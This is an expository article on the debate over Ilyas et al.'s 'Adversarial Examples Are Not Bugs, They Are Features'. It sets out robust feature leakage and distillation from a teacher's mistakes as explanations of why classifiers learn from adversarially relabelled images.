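# Robust feature leakage and distillation as explanations of learning from adversarially relabelled images

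## The relabelled-dataset experiments and what they were taken to show

Robust feature leakage and distillation are two proposed explanations for an odd result about image classifiers, which are programs that learn from labelled pictures to name what a new picture contains. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) reported the result in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*. They altered a whole training set of pictures too slightly for a person to notice, gave the pictures labels that looked wrong, and trained new classifiers only on these pictures. The new classifiers still named unaltered pictures correctly far more often than chance. Ilyas and colleagues concluded that the alterations carried patterns that people cannot see but that do go with the classes. The leakage explanation is that the alterations instead carry faint traces of patterns that people do see. The distillation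 explanation is that the new classifier copies the old classifier that the researchers used to choose the alterations.

### Adversarial examples

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered slightly so that a classifier gets it wrong. In the targeted version the attacker also picks the wrong answer in advance. Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, gives the usual definition: for a classifier C, an image x and a target class t, a targeted adversarial example is an image x′ with

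‖x′ − x‖ ≤ ε and C(x′) = t.

The number ε is the perturbation budget, the largest change the attacker may make. Most of the experiments here measure the change in the L2 norm, the square root of the sum of the squared changes to all the pixel values, which are scaled from 0 to 1. A budget of 0.5 is small. A picture from CIFAR-10, a standard collection of tiny photographs in ten classes, has 32 × 32 pixels with three colour values each, or 3,072 values in all. A change of 0.5 spread evenly over them would move each by about 0.009, a little over two steps on the usual 0 to 255 scale.

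The standard way to find such an image is projected gradient descent, or PGD. A classifier has a loss, a number that is low when it confidently gives the answer in question. PGD starts at the original image, computes the direction in pixel space that lowers the loss for the target class t fastest, and takes a small step that way:

x_next = Π( x_now − α · g ),

where g is the gradient of the loss scaled to length one, α is the step size, and Π pulls the image back to the nearest permitted one whenever a step has carried it outside the budget. The attacker repeats this some tens or hundreds of times.

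Before 2019, many researchers regarded adversarial examples as aberrations caused by the geometry of high-dimensional spaces or by statistical accidents in the training data. If that were right, better training should eventually remove them. Ilyas and colleagues proposed that classifiers are vulnerable to adversarial examples largely because they use every signal in the data that predicts the label, including signals that mean nothing to a person.

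### Useful, robust and non-robust features

To make this precise they define a feature as any function f that turns an image into a single number. How furry the image looks would be one. They write the definitions for two classes, with the label y equal to +1 or −1, and they shift and scale each feature so that it has mean zero and variance one over the data. A feature is ρ-useful, for some ρ above zero, if it correlates with the true label:

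E[ y · f(x) ] ≥ ρ. (1)

E stands for the average over images and labels from the data. A useful feature is also γ-robustly useful, for some γ above zero, if the correlation survives the worst perturbation δ in the permitted set Δ(x):

E[ inf over δ in Δ(x) of y · f(x + δ) ] ≥ γ. (2)

A useful, non-robust feature passes the first test with a ρ clearly above zero and fails the second for every γ from zero upwards.

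If a linear feature f is a weighted sum of pixel values, the worst L2 perturbation of size ε lowers y · f(x) by exactly ε times the length of the weight vector. When this product is 0.5, a feature with usefulness 0.8 keeps 0.3 under attack and counts as robust. A feature with usefulness 0.2 drops to −0.3 and is non-robust. It helps on ordinary images, but an attacker can make it point, on average, to the wrong class.

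In this framework, a classifier computes a weighted sum of its features and predicts a label from the sign of the sum. For a deep network, Ilyas and colleagues take the features to be the activations of the second-to-last layer, which feed a linear classifier. Ordinary training adjusts the weights to make the sum agree with the labels. Only a feature's usefulness matters for this, so equally useful robust and non-robust features get equal weight. Adversarial training instead perturbs each training image as harmfully as the perturbation budget allows before the network learns from it, which drives the network away from non-robust features. Researchers call the resulting network a robust model.

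The definition is broader than the idea behind it. Ilyas and colleagues concede that a feature could count as useful and non-robust merely because it combines a visible, robust cue with a useless component that an attacker can manipulate. Nakkiran calls the definition vacuous. He argues that for every robust feature there is a non-robust one that takes the same values on all the natural data and differs only on other inputs, so every dataset has "non-robust features" in this sense. His point about the formulas seems right, which means that they cannot settle anything about real images on their own and the case has to rest on the experiments.

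### How the two training sets were made

The procedure has five steps. Ilyas and colleagues carried it out on CIFAR-10 and on Restricted ImageNet, a subset of the ImageNet photograph collection with the original classes merged into nine groups such as "dog", "bird" and "insect".

1. Train a ResNet-50, a common image network, in the ordinary way on the original, correctly labelled training images. In the later debate this network is the teacher.
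2. For each training image, choose a target class t. For the random-label set, draw t at random from all the classes. For the fixed-label set, take the class after the image's own in a fixed order, t = (y + 1) mod 10 on CIFAR-10, so that every cat becomes a "deer", every dog a "frog", and the last class wraps round to the first.
3. Use PGD against the teacher to push the image towards t, with an L2 budget of 0.5 on CIFAR-10 and 3 on Restricted ImageNet. In both cases PGD takes 100 steps of size 0.1.
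4. File the perturbed image under t and throw the true label away.
5. Train a new network, the student, on these image-label pairs alone. Then test it on the original test images, which nobody has perturbed, against their true labels. The result is its clean accuracy.

On CIFAR-10, the total length of the PGD steps is twenty times the perturbation budget, so PGD can easily reach the edge of the permitted region and search along it. To a person, the finished images look like the originals with the wrong labels.

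How visible content correlates with the new labels depends on how t is chosen. With random targets, a picture of a cat is as likely to be labelled "ship" as "cat", so before the perturbation no visible feature correlates with the new labels. The draw includes the image's own class, so about one CIFAR-10 image in ten keeps its true label. Ilyas and colleagues aimed for a training set in which E[ y · f(x) ], with y now the new label, is above zero for features that are non-robustly useful on the original data and close to zero for all others.

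Under the fixed rule, the visible features do predict the new labels very well, but the association is wrong, since everything that looks like a cat is labelled "deer". The authors wanted non-robust features to correlate positively with the new label and robust features to correlate negatively with it, partly because they had leakage in mind. In both cases, as they acknowledge, PGD against a trained network only approximates the intended condition, because nobody can list a network's features and edit them one by one.

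### What the students scored

| Training set | CIFAR-10 | Restricted ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Original images and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Random-label set | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Fixed-label set | 43.7% | 64.4% |

All six figures are accuracies on the original test images. Chance on CIFAR-10 is 10%. The fixed-label score of 43.7% is the lower of the two but the more surprising, because the student could have learned a reliable visible rule from its training images instead. A student that learned exactly that rule would call every test cat a deer and score close to zero.

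CIFAR-10 is a cleaner test than Restricted ImageNet, whose nine groups are so unequal in size that its figures need a different baseline. "Dog" covers 118 of the 203 original classes. If the test images follow the same proportions, a classifier that always answered "dog" would score about 58%, not far below 64.4%. Neither relabelled set would train a classifier to do this, however, because random labels are spread evenly across the nine groups and the fixed rule gives dog images another group's label.

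Ilyas and colleagues searched over learning rates, batch sizes and the use of data augmentation (random changes to the training images), and chose different settings for the two CIFAR-10 sets. They used a learning rate of 0.01 with augmentation for the random-label set and 0.1 without it for the fixed-label set, so the twenty-point gap between the two students need not come from the labels alone. They could not tune these settings on held-out data in the usual way, because images held out from a relabelled set carry the same odd labels. To guard against settings that happened to suit the original test images, they also tested the students on CIFAR-10.1, a newer test set that other researchers had collected to imitate the original. The random-label student scored 55% there, somewhat lower than on the original test set, and the fixed-label student scored 44%, which was no lower than before.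 Luck with one test set is therefore not a plausible explanation for the students' accuracy.

The size of the budget may matter more. In a published review, a NeurIPS referee for *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (2019) praised the experiments as creative and thorough, and asked how sensitive the fixed-label result was to the budget, ε. Nakkiran reran the experiment with a smaller network (a ResNet-18), an L2 budget of 2.5 and only ten PGD steps, and his fixed-label student reached 33.2% on clean images. The effect survived, but he changed several things at once, so the ten-point drop from the original result cannot be attributed to the budget.

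### The inference, and the two worlds behind it

Ilyas and colleagues conclude from these results that non-robust features alone are enough for a fair degree of accuracy on natural images, and that ordinary classifiers rely on them even when robust features are available. They reason that the perturbation is the only systematic link between image and label in the random-label set, so a student that learns the labels must have learned patterns in the perturbations. Because the student also classifies unperturbed test images well, those patterns must occur in natural images and correlate with the true classes. The patterns must also be non-robust, since a change of 0.5 was enough to add them. The evidence from the fixed-label set seems stronger, because the student learned these patterns even though the robust features also predicted the labels reliably.

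A companion experiment, which used a robust model to filter the training data, supports the same conclusion. For each training image, the researchers started from an unrelated picture, altered it until the robust model's internal features matched those of the training image, and gave it that image's label. A network trained in the ordinary way on these altered images scored 85.4% on clean test images and about 48% on test images adversarially perturbed with a budget of 0.25. Ordinary training on the original images gave 4.5% under the same attack. Ordinary training on the filtered data therefore produced a fairly robust network, which suggests that the weakness comes partly from the data rather than from the training method alone.

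Replying to critics in *Discussion and Author Responses*, Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2019) frame the argument as a choice between two worlds. In World 1, adversarial perturbations exploit model sensitivities that are unrelated to the classes. These sensitivities are bugs that a better-trained model would lack. In World 2, the perturbations flip features that do predict the label, and debugging cannot remove the weakness because the model is using true information about the data.

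They illustrate World 1 with a simplified example. A classifier puts a large weight on some feature f that is useless for classifying natural images. An attacker can get one class by making f slightly positive and the other by making it slightly negative. A student trained on the attacked images, labelled with the attacker's targets, comes to depend on f because its sign perfectly predicts the label in that training set. On natural test images, the sign of f is unrelated to the class, so the student does no better than chance.

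World 2 differs only in that f leans slightly positive for cats and slightly negative for dogs in natural photographs. The attack and the student's training work as before, but the rule the student learns now also holds on the test images. A student generalises only in World 2, and the real students did generalise, so Engstrom and colleagues conclude that at least some adversarial perturbations belong to World 2.

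The claim is narrower than the original paper's title suggests. Engstrom and colleagues deny having said that adversarial examples cannot be bugs or that they come purely from the dataset, and they accept earlier proofs that overfitting to a finite sample can produce them. Nakkiran, who built perturbations from which student models learn almost nothing about the true classes, argues that both kinds of adversarial example exist, bugs and features, and that standard PGD happens to find the features. Engstrom and colleagues agree, but maintain that fixing bugs will not eliminate adversarial examples as long as some of them depend on useful features.

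The cartoon shows that a student's clean accuracy must come from something that holds in both natural and perturbed images, but not what that something is. A faint version of a visible feature would explain the accuracy as well as an invisible feature would. The student might also be learning the teacher's whole way of classifying images, of which the perturbation patterns are only a part.

### Distillation and dark knowledge

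The second possibility has a long-established relative. Knowledge distillation means training one model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher, so that the student comes to behave like it. Hinton, Vinyals and Dean (2015), in *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network*, used it to pack what a large network had learned into a small one. Their student learns from the full list of probabilities that the teacher gives to all the classes. To get these, the teacher turns its raw score z_i for each class i into a probability

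q_i = exp(z_i / T) / Σ_j exp(z_j / T),

where a higher "temperature" T evens the probabilities out and makes the small ones easier to learn from. The small ones are informative. A picture of a BMW has very little chance of passing for a garbage truck, Hinton and colleagues point out, but far more than of passing for a carrot. Researchers call this kind of information dark knowledge: what a teacher's outputs reveal beyond the correct class, such as which wrong classes an image resembles. It can go a long way. Hinton and colleagues distilled a network for handwritten digits using no pictures of the digit 3 at all, and once they had corrected the student's bias against that answer, it recognised 98.6% of the 3s in the test set.

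With the relabelled sets, the student gets a single label for each image and no probabilities, so this is not distillation in the textbook sense. The student can learn about the teacher only from how images are paired with labels, but a teacher shaped every pair. Ilyas and colleagues themselves described their companion experiment as a form of distillation, though they changed only the training set and left the training process alone.

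### The exchange in Distill

The paper appeared on 6 May 2019 and drew much discussion. *Distill*, an online machine learning journal, invited researchers to comment and published six comments on 6 August, with the original authors' replies. *A Discussion of Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Engstrom, Gilmer and colleagues, 2019), which introduces the exchange, reports that some commenters spent weeks on replications and that no attempt failed. Gabriel Goh, then at OpenAI, reproduced both relabelling experiments with L2 perturbations, and Nakkiran reproduced the fixed-label one under two ways of measuring the perturbation budget. Both had been sceptical at first. The dispute since then has been over how to interpret the results.

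Two of the comments proposed other mechanisms. In *Robust Feature Leakage*, Goh (2019) suggested that when PGD pushes an image towards a class, it also adds a faint trace of that class's robust features, and he devised a test of how much a student could learn from those traces alone. In *Learning from Incorrectly Labeled Data*, Wallace (2019) argued that a training set whose wrong labels come from a trained model leaks information about that model, so the student is indirectly distilling its teacher. He supported this by showing that students could learn from wrong labels on unperturbed images.

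## The leakage view: faint robust features in the perturbations

The conclusion from the random-label set depends on the plausible assumption that small perturbations can add only non-robust features. Park, Wei and colleagues (2021) state this outright in *On Distinctive Properties of Universal Perturbations*, writing that a perturbation held within a small budget "can only yield non-robust features by definition". One of them, Aleksander Mądry, also worked on the original paper. In a footnote, however, they allow for an exception, which Goh had called robust feature leakage.

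A robust feature's correlation with the true label starts high, and by definition an attacker can reduce it only by a limited amount. But when the new labels are random, the feature's correlation with them starts at zero, and a perturbation far too weak to reverse the feature can still make that correlation positive.

### The derivation for a linear feature

Take the two-class setting again, with a linear feature f(x) = w·x that has mean zero and variance one. Let t be the new label, which a coin toss sets to +1 or −1. The toss has nothing to do with the picture, so

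E[ t · f(x) ] = E[ t ] · E[ f(x) ] = 0.

PGD now adds a perturbation δ of length ε. Because f is linear, its value changes by exactly w·δ, and the correlation with the new label becomes

E[ t · f(x + δ) ] = 0 + E[ t · (w·δ) ] = ε · |w| · cos θ. (3)

Here |w| is the length of the weight vector, and θ is the angle between w and t·δ, the perturbation with its sign reversed when the target is −1. If the angle varies between images, cos θ stands for the average cosine. The reversal matters because PGD perturbs each image toward its target. If it raises the feature when the target is +1 and lowers it when the target is −1, both changes increase the correlation.

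Suppose the feature's clean correlation with the true label is 0.6, and the largest shift the budget allows, ε · |w|, is 0.1. The worst attack can only lower the correlation to 0.5, so the feature is robust. If the cosine is 0.5, the leaked correlation is 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.05. That is small next to 0.6, but it is detectable across CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images. The product t · f(x) has variance one, so its average over the training set has a standard error of 1/√50,000, or about 0.0045. The leak is about 11 standard errors from zero, which is too far to be explained by chance.

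The cosine is the least certain of these numbers. In a space of 3,072 dimensions, a random direction typically has a cosine of only about 0.02 with w, and the average over many random directions is zero because the sign is equally likely to be positive or negative. The teacher's perturbations are not random, though. The teacher learned from correctly labelled photographs, so it presumably relies partly on visible features, and the direction that raises its score for a class should partly align with them. Even an average cosine of 0.09 would put the leak two standard errors from zero.

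Equation (3) does not include the clean correlation of 0.6. The size of the leak depends on how easily a perturbation moves the feature, and a robust feature can be fairly easy to move if it is useful enough to still predict the class afterwards. The two features from the earlier example both have a maximum shift of 0.5, but one has usefulness 0.8 and the other 0.2. At equal cosines, PGD adds them to the training set equally strongly, even though only the first is robust and its correlation with the class on clean images is four times as strong.

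Real photographs are probably less favourable to leakage. In a second comment, *Two Examples of Useful, Non-Robust Features* (2019), Goh took the main directions along which CIFAR-10 images of trucks and frogs vary as linear features, and plotted each feature's usefulness for telling the two classes apart against its robustness. The coarse patterns were both more useful and more robust than the fine-grained ones, so among these features, those that best identify a class tend to be the ones that a small perturbation changes least.

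### Why a faint trace can be enough

The student only has to classify clean images, where the feature appears at full strength, not reproduce the teacher's perturbations. A student with one feature f predicts the sign of a · f(x), where a is a learned weight. Every positive a gives the same predictions, so the student only has to learn the sign of a from the training set, and a correlation of 0.05 over 50,000 images is ample evidence for that.

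A student can score much higher on clean test images than on its training labels. Suppose that within each class the feature from the worked example follows a bell curve, centred on +0.6 for one class and −0.6 for the other, with a standard deviation of 0.8 (which makes the overall variance one). If the perturbation moves every image by 0.05 towards its new label, a student with the correct sign gets just under 52% of the training labels right. The same rule is right on about 77% of clean test images.

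With many features, scaling all the weights by the same factor still does not change the predictions, but changing their proportions does. A student that learns from leaks will tend to weight each feature by how far the teacher pushed it rather than by how well it identifies the class, which lowers the student's accuracy somewhat. A large network can also memorise the labels of individual images, and may do so when the signal they share is faint. The same training set also contains non-robust features that may predict the new labels much better, and a student can use those instead. The derivation therefore proves that visible features can leak through a small perturbation, but not that a real student learned much from them.

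### Goh's test

To find out how much the leaked features could teach, Goh gave a classifier nothing else to learn from. This required features that he could prove to be robust. The original definition covers only two classes and CIFAR-10 has ten, so he proposed two ways of extending it:

- **Specification 1.** For at least one of the ten classes, the feature is robustly useful with γ = 0 under all L2 perturbations of up to 0.25. In other words, the worst such perturbation does not push its average correlation with that class below zero.
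- **Specification 2.** The feature comes from a robust model whose predictions stay the same for at least 80% of the test images, however one perturbs them within an L2 distance of 0.25.

The second condition is about the model as a whole, and it requires only that the predictions be stable, not that they be right.

Goh trained a robust linear classifier on CIFAR-10 and used its ten class scores, f_i(x) = w_i·x, as the features. Because these features are linear, their robustness can be proved, whereas for a deep network one can usually show only that an attack failed. Moving the input by a distance of at most 0.25 changes the score f_i by at most 0.25 · |w_i|, and one class's lead over another by at most 0.25 · |w_i − w_j|. Either specification can be checked directly from these bounds, and the ten features met both.

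He then reduced every image in the relabelled sets to these ten numbers, trained a linear classifier to predict the new labels from them, and tested it on the original test images with their true labels. The classifier scored 23.5% when trained on the random-label set and 6.81% when trained on the fixed-label set. Chance is 10%, with a standard error of 0.3 points on 10,000 test images, so sampling error in the test set does not explain either score's difference from chance.

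The score of 23.5% is direct evidence of leakage. Before the perturbation the ten features had no systematic relation to the random labels, so PGD must have put one there, and it was strong enough to more than double the chance score. Goh concluded that readers should treat the random-label result with caution, because robust features can account for a non-trivial part of it. (He set the 23.5% against a total of 88%, which seems to be the Restricted ImageNet figure, since the CIFAR-10 student scored 63.3%.)

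Goh called the 23.5% a weak lower bound and suggested that non-linear features, for instance from a robust deep network, might raise it. This seems right, because ten linear scores are a crude description of a photograph, and a richer set of robust features could well pick up more of what leaked. But the bound applies to what a learner could get from leaked features alone. The original student had the whole image, and it may have relied on these features less than Goh's classifier did, or hardly at all.

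Goh certified his features as robust at a radius of 0.25, but Ilyas and colleagues made the CIFAR-10 sets with a budget of 0.5. A linear feature with a clean correlation of 0.3 and a weight length of 1 keeps a correlation of 0.05 at the smaller radius and drops to −0.2 at the larger one. If some of the ten features are like this, they were non-robust at the radius used in the experiment, and part of the 23.5% is not leakage in the strict sense. Such features are unlikely to account for all of the 23.5%, because the ten came from a model trained to resist attack.

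Goh found no evidence of leakage on the fixed-label set. The score was below chance, as expected when visible features predict the wrong class, and he described this as negative leakage, or an "influx". He judged the result on this set to be better supported, and thought that non-robust features plausibly drive most of the accuracy, as the original paper argued.

### The authors' reply

Engstrom and colleagues accepted the concern about random labels as valid. They illustrated it with a feature that equals 1 for every cat and −1 for every dog, which is robust under a budget of 0.1. When labels are assigned at random, the feature has zero correlation with them, but a targeted attack can then make the correlation slightly positive.

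The formula printed with this example leaves out a sign. It moves every image by η·∇f(x), a small step that raises the feature, whatever the new label is. With random labels, that would leave the correlation at zero, because the labels would still be unrelated to the images. The step has to raise the feature for images labelled "cat" and lower it for those labelled "dog", as in equation (3). With this correction, the example is a special case of the derivation above and supports the original conclusion that small perturbations can encode robust features in a dataset that starts with no useful ones.

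Ilyas and colleagues write that after the perturbation the robust features can be "only slightly correlated" with the random labels, and in a footnote they cite Goh's measurement as showing that leakage yields a small amount of test accuracy. But the worked example shows that a slight correlation can have a large effect, since a correlation of 0.05 was enough to raise a one-feature student's accuracy from 50% to 77%.

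In their reply, Engstrom and colleagues still used the random-label set to support two claims. The first is that adversarial examples made with PGD alter real features of the data. Leakage is consistent with this claim, since a leaked robust feature is also a real feature. The second is that models can learn from training data that looks mislabelled and meaningless to people. This remains true, but it is less striking if much of the student's accuracy came from leakage. The student would then have learned from the same kind of pattern that people use, at a strength too low for them to notice. Engstrom and colleagues relied on the fixed-label set for their main thesis.

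Their concession affects later research because other researchers have adopted the relabelling experiment as a general test. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) sorts adversarial examples into those that exploit features of the data and those that exploit bugs. One expected property of the first group is that a model trained on them, with the attacker's targets as labels, does non-trivially well on the original test set. Leakage does not invalidate the test for distinguishing features from bugs, but when the labels are random, passing the test does not show whether the features were robust.

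### Tests with deep networks

Some of the best evidence that a deep student can learn from a leak comes from the original paper. Ilyas and colleagues repeated the random-label experiment with a robust teacher, adversarially trained with a budget of 0.5. Small perturbations seldom change such a teacher's prediction, so they expected the perturbations to contain little of use, and they presented the student's poor accuracy as confirmation. But the student reached 25.2% on clean CIFAR-10 images. PGD had mostly shifted robust features without reversing them, as in the derivation, and an ordinary deep network learned enough from this to score 15 points above chance. The figure comes from the end of training, when accuracy had already fallen from a higher level.

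Some of the 25.2% may have another source, because robust training does not remove every weakness. The paper's adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network scored 90.8% on clean images and 70.9% under attack with the same budget, so an attacker could still change its prediction on about a fifth of the images.

Park and colleagues took up Goh's suggestion of using features from a robust deep network, though they applied it to a different kind of perturbation. A universal perturbation is a single pattern that pushes many different images towards the same class. Magnified, such patterns contain recognisable dog and cat heads, birds, and the outlines of cars, so leakage is an obvious suspect. The researchers built a random-label set from universal perturbations on a ten-class subset of ImageNet, limiting the change to each pixel value to 8/255. A student trained from scratch on this set scored 26.5%.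 They then took the second-to-last layers of several networks already trained on the original images, and fitted only a linear classifier on top:

| Source of the fixed features | Accuracy on original test images |
|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 36.9% |
| Ordinary network, different random start | 35.0% |
| Ordinary network, different architecture (VGG16) | 26.4% |
| Robust network | 22.3% |

They conclude that some leakage occurs but cannot account for the whole signal, partly because the robust features' 22.3% is below the 26.5% of the student trained from scratch. That comparison is weaker than it looks because features learned in advance, including the robust ones, have an advantage. Two of the ordinary networks' feature sets beat the student trained from scratch by a wide margin. It is fairer to compare the robust features with the ordinary ones in the table. The robust features recover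 clearly less, although the gap shrinks to four points when the ordinary network has a different architecture.

Park and colleagues also amplified the universal perturbations. If these mainly made small changes to robust features, a large enough multiple should change a robust network's predictions. Ordinary networks predicted the target class more often as the perturbation grew, while the robust network did not respond at any scale. This counts against leakage as the main signal in universal perturbations. It is weaker evidence about the original experiment, because standard perturbations on the same images are a much richer source of signal, and a student trained on them scored 78.7%.

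Springer, Mitchell and Kenyon (2021), in *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird*, tested for leakage by changing the test images. Their random-label student scored 46.8% on ordinary CIFAR-10 test images. They then used robust networks to rebuild those images with the companion experiment's filtering method, so that only robust features should be useful for classifying them. The student scored between 21.4% and 23.4% on the rebuilt images. A student that had learned nothing connected with robust features should have scored 10%.

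Leakage would explain this score, as Springer and colleagues recognised. As a control, they trained another student on fixed labels, where visible features point to the wrong class, and it scored between 11.1% and 14.3% on the rebuilt images. They take the small margin over chance as evidence for a different idea, entanglement. On this view, many non-robust features respond to small, fragile parts of visible patterns, such as a dog's nose or a cat's whiskers, rather than to unrelated statistical quirks of the dataset. If so, some of what the student learned was non-robust by definition but still part of patterns that people can see.

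### Whether people can see what leaks

None of these tests involved people. They used robustness as a stand-in for visibility, and Goh printed the weights of his ten features for readers to inspect. Menn, Feng and colleagues (2023) tested visibility directly in *Investigating Human-Identifiable Features Hidden in Adversarial Perturbations*. They suspected that perturbations contain recognisable shapes hidden by noise that differs from one network to the next. For each of 200 ImageNet photographs, they averaged 2,700 perturbations, computed from 270 networks using ten slightly noisy copies of the photograph per network. Participants who saw only the averaged perturbation from a close relative of PGD picked the right class from twenty options 80.7% of the time, compared with 5% expected from guessing.

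The shapes also accounted for much of the loss in accuracy. When Menn and colleagues kept only the part of the perturbation inside the object's outline, the average accuracy of four test networks fell from 81.8% to between 32.2% and 37.0%, depending on the attack. The part outside the outline lowered it only to between 60.6% and 69.0%. *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception* (Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues, 2023) reports evidence that people respond to such patterns even without averaging.

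The participants in the averaging experiment, however, saw untargeted attacks, which push an image away from its own class without aiming at another. The shape they recognised was a kind of negative of the object already in the photograph. To explain learning from the relabelled sets, the perturbations would instead have to add traces of the target class to a picture of something else. Menn and colleagues report that targeted attacks tend to add such features. They present their findings as helping to explain the role of non-robust features, but do not rule out other causes.

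The result depended on averaging. Before averaging, an independent network could not identify the class from a single network's perturbations any better than by guessing, scoring between 4.5% and 5.5%. Training a student also involves some averaging, since a CIFAR-10 student sees about 5,000 different images pushed towards each class. But all of these perturbations come from one teacher, so that teacher's peculiarities do not cancel out the way each network's did across 270 networks.

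## The distillation view: learning from a teacher's errors

The leakage explanation still places the cause inside the perturbation. Wallace trained a student on unperturbed CIFAR-10 photographs, using wrong labels chosen by a trained model. No features could leak through a perturbation, but the student still learned to classify clean test images. He argues that the trained model's mistakes depend on what it had learned about the true classes from correctly labelled data, so a new model can recover part of this from the mistakes alone.

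### A training set of nothing but mistakes

Wallace trained a ResNet-18 on the correctly labelled CIFAR-10 training set for only two epochs (passes through the data). It then classified 62.5% of its training images and 63.1% of the test images correctly. He replaced the labels of all 50,000 training images with the network's predictions and discarded every image it had classified correctly. This left 18,768 unaltered photographs, all with wrong labels. A new ResNet-18, trained from random weights on these alone for 50 epochs, scored 49.7% on the original test set.

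Chance is 10%, but a student could easily have scored lower. Because the correct predictions had been removed, no cat image in the training set was labelled "cat". A student that learned to recognise cats and which labels go with them would have learned never to label a cat image "cat". If the wrong labels had been drawn at random from the other nine classes, the absence of the correct label would have been the only pattern in the data, and a student that learned it would have scored close to zero. The 49.7% must therefore come from how the teacher chose among the nine wrong labels.

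A perfect copy of the teacher would have scored 63.1%. The student, using 38% of the images, scored 39.7 points above chance, about three quarters of the teacher's margin of 53.1 points.

The design required stopping the teacher's training early. A fully trained network classifies nearly all of its training images correctly, which would have left almost no errors to train the student on. A half-trained network's mistakes are presumably also more regular than the few odd ones that remain after long training, and so easier to learn from. The 49.7% figure may depend a good deal on this choice of teacher.

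### How a wrong label carries information

The teacher labels each image with the class it scores highest. When it labels a dog "cat", the picture probably has something catlike about it, such as pointed ears. A student trained on many such mislabelled dogs, deer and frogs learns to connect these features with the label "cat". The real cats in the test set have the same features, usually more of them, so the student can recognise them without ever having seen a correctly labelled cat.

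This is a small part of what Hinton called dark knowledge. The term comes from *Dark knowledge*, lecture slides by Hinton, Vinyals and Dean, which give the example of a group of trained networks classifying a picture of a dog. The networks assign a probability of 0.9 to "dog", 0.1 to "cat", one in a million to "cow" and one in a billion to "car". A soft label contains all four probabilities, while a hard label keeps only "dog". At a temperature of 5, the formula given earlier turns the probabilities into roughly 0.58, 0.37, 0.04 and 0.01.

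Wallace's student got only hard labels, but those labels were the teacher's mistakes. If we already know that a picture shows a dog, we learn only that the teacher was right when it answers "dog", but when it answers "cat" we learn that it ranks "cat" above "dog" and above other classes such as "cow" and "car". A mistake therefore reveals the top of the ranking that a soft label would give in full.

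In *Dataset Distillation for Memorized Data*, Behrens and Zdeborová (2025) show how little a hard label conveys about a teacher that makes no mistakes. They scattered points on a plane, randomly gave each point one of three labels, and trained a small network until it had memorised them all. They then trained a student on 60% of the points and tested it on the other 40%, which the teacher had memorised but the student had never seen. The student scored about 30% with hard labels, roughly chance, and about 50% with the teacher's soft labels. Because the teacher was right on every point, its hard labels were the original random labels and contained no information specific to the teacher. Its soft labels contained enough of that information for the student to reproduce some of what the teacher had memorised about the other points. Behrens and Zdeborová add that researchers still do not know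 exactly what dark knowledge consists of.

According to Hinton's slides, one hard label from N classes constrains the student by at most log N bits on average. A CIFAR-10 label known to be wrong can be any of nine classes, so it carries at most log₂ 9 ≈ 3.2 bits, and all 18,768 labels together hold at most about 59,500 bits. A ResNet-18 has about eleven million weights, so the student cannot have reconstructed the teacher's weights from so few bits. It must have learned a simpler approximation of the teacher's behaviour, with help from the images and from whatever tendencies two networks of the same design share.

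Soft labels carry far more information than hard labels. In a speech recognition experiment, Hinton and colleagues trained a large network on 3% of their data, about 20 million examples. With ordinary hard labels, it classified at most 44.5% of the test frames (short slices of sound) correctly before further training made it worse. With soft labels from a network trained on all the data, it reached 57.0%, close to that network's own 58.9%. Because the hard labels came from the dataset rather than from a teacher's mistakes, this comparison measures how much soft labels improve ordinary training and doesn't test how much a network can learn from a teacher's errors.

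### Recognising a digit without having seen one

The experiment with the missing 3s used MNIST, a set of small pictures of handwritten digits. Hinton and colleagues trained a large network that made 67 mistakes on the 10,000 test digits. A smaller network made 146 when it trained on its own, and 74 when it also learned to match the large network's soft labels. When the smaller network learned from soft labels in the same way but its training set contained no 3s, it made 206 mistakes. Of these, 133 were on the 1,010 test pictures of a 3, so it recognised about 87% of the 3s.

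Most of the remaining mistakes came from the bias, a fixed number that a network adds to each class's score whatever the picture. A student trained without any 3s learns a bias for "3" that is much too low. After the researchers raised it by 3.5, the student made 109 mistakes, 14 of them on 3s, which gives the 98.6% mentioned earlier. They chose the value that worked best on the test set, so that figure is slightly inflated. Another student, trained only on 7s and 8s, got 47.3% of all test digits wrong, and 13.2% after they lowered the biases for those two digits.

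The student could learn about 3s because other digits sometimes resemble them. The teacher might give one handwritten 2 a probability of one in a million of being a 3 and one in a billion of being a 7, and another 2 the reverse. From these small probabilities over thousands of pictures, the student learns which strokes count towards a 3.

This experiment would have failed with hard labels, because the teacher classifies nearly every digit correctly. With the 3s removed, hardly any pictures would be labelled "3", and the student would have almost nothing to learn that digit from. Wallace avoided this problem by using pictures that aren't of digits. He trained a simple network on MNIST to 99.1% accuracy and ran it on the training images of FashionMNIST, a collection of small greyscale pictures of clothes in the same format. He labelled each picture with only the network's top answer, so a dress,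 for instance, got the label "8". A new network trained on the clothes with these labels scored 91.04% on the MNIST test digits. When he normalised the clothing images with the mean and variance of MNIST, the score rose to 94.5%, which suggests that part of the shortfall came from differences in brightness and contrast.

The teacher must have used all ten digit labels on the clothes, because each digit makes up about a tenth of the test set and a student that never predicted one of the digits could hardly have reached 94.5%. A dress labelled "8" presumably shares some pattern with real 8s, perhaps a narrow middle between two wider parts, and the student learned to connect that pattern with the label.

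This experiment is his clearest evidence that the labels carried the information. The student trained on images of clothes, which contained no digits or perturbations and had no true digit class that could have helped it. It must have learned the connection between shapes and digit names from the teacher. However, MNIST is an easy task on which a few simple cues about shape help a lot, and the same method may not work nearly as well for photographs.

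### Two rules that fit the same errors

A student trained only on mistakes can explain its labels in more than one way. The simplest case has two classes, y = +1 and y = −1, and a linear teacher that predicts the sign of w·x. With only two classes, a wrong answer has to be the opposite of the right one. So for every image that the teacher gets wrong,

sign(w·x) = −y. (4)

The left side is the teacher's rule, and the right side is the true rule with the labels swapped. Both predict every label in the student's training set perfectly, so the training labels don't favor either one. On clean images, the teacher's rule is as accurate as the teacher, while the swapped rule has zero accuracy.

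Suppose, for example, that the images are points spread evenly over a disc, and that the true class is +1 to the right of a vertical line through the centre and −1 to the left. The teacher also separates the classes with a straight line through the centre, but its line is tilted 36° from the vertical. Its labels are wrong in two opposite 36° wedges, which cover 20% of the disc, so its accuracy is 80%. The student trains on the points in these wedges, with the teacher's labels.

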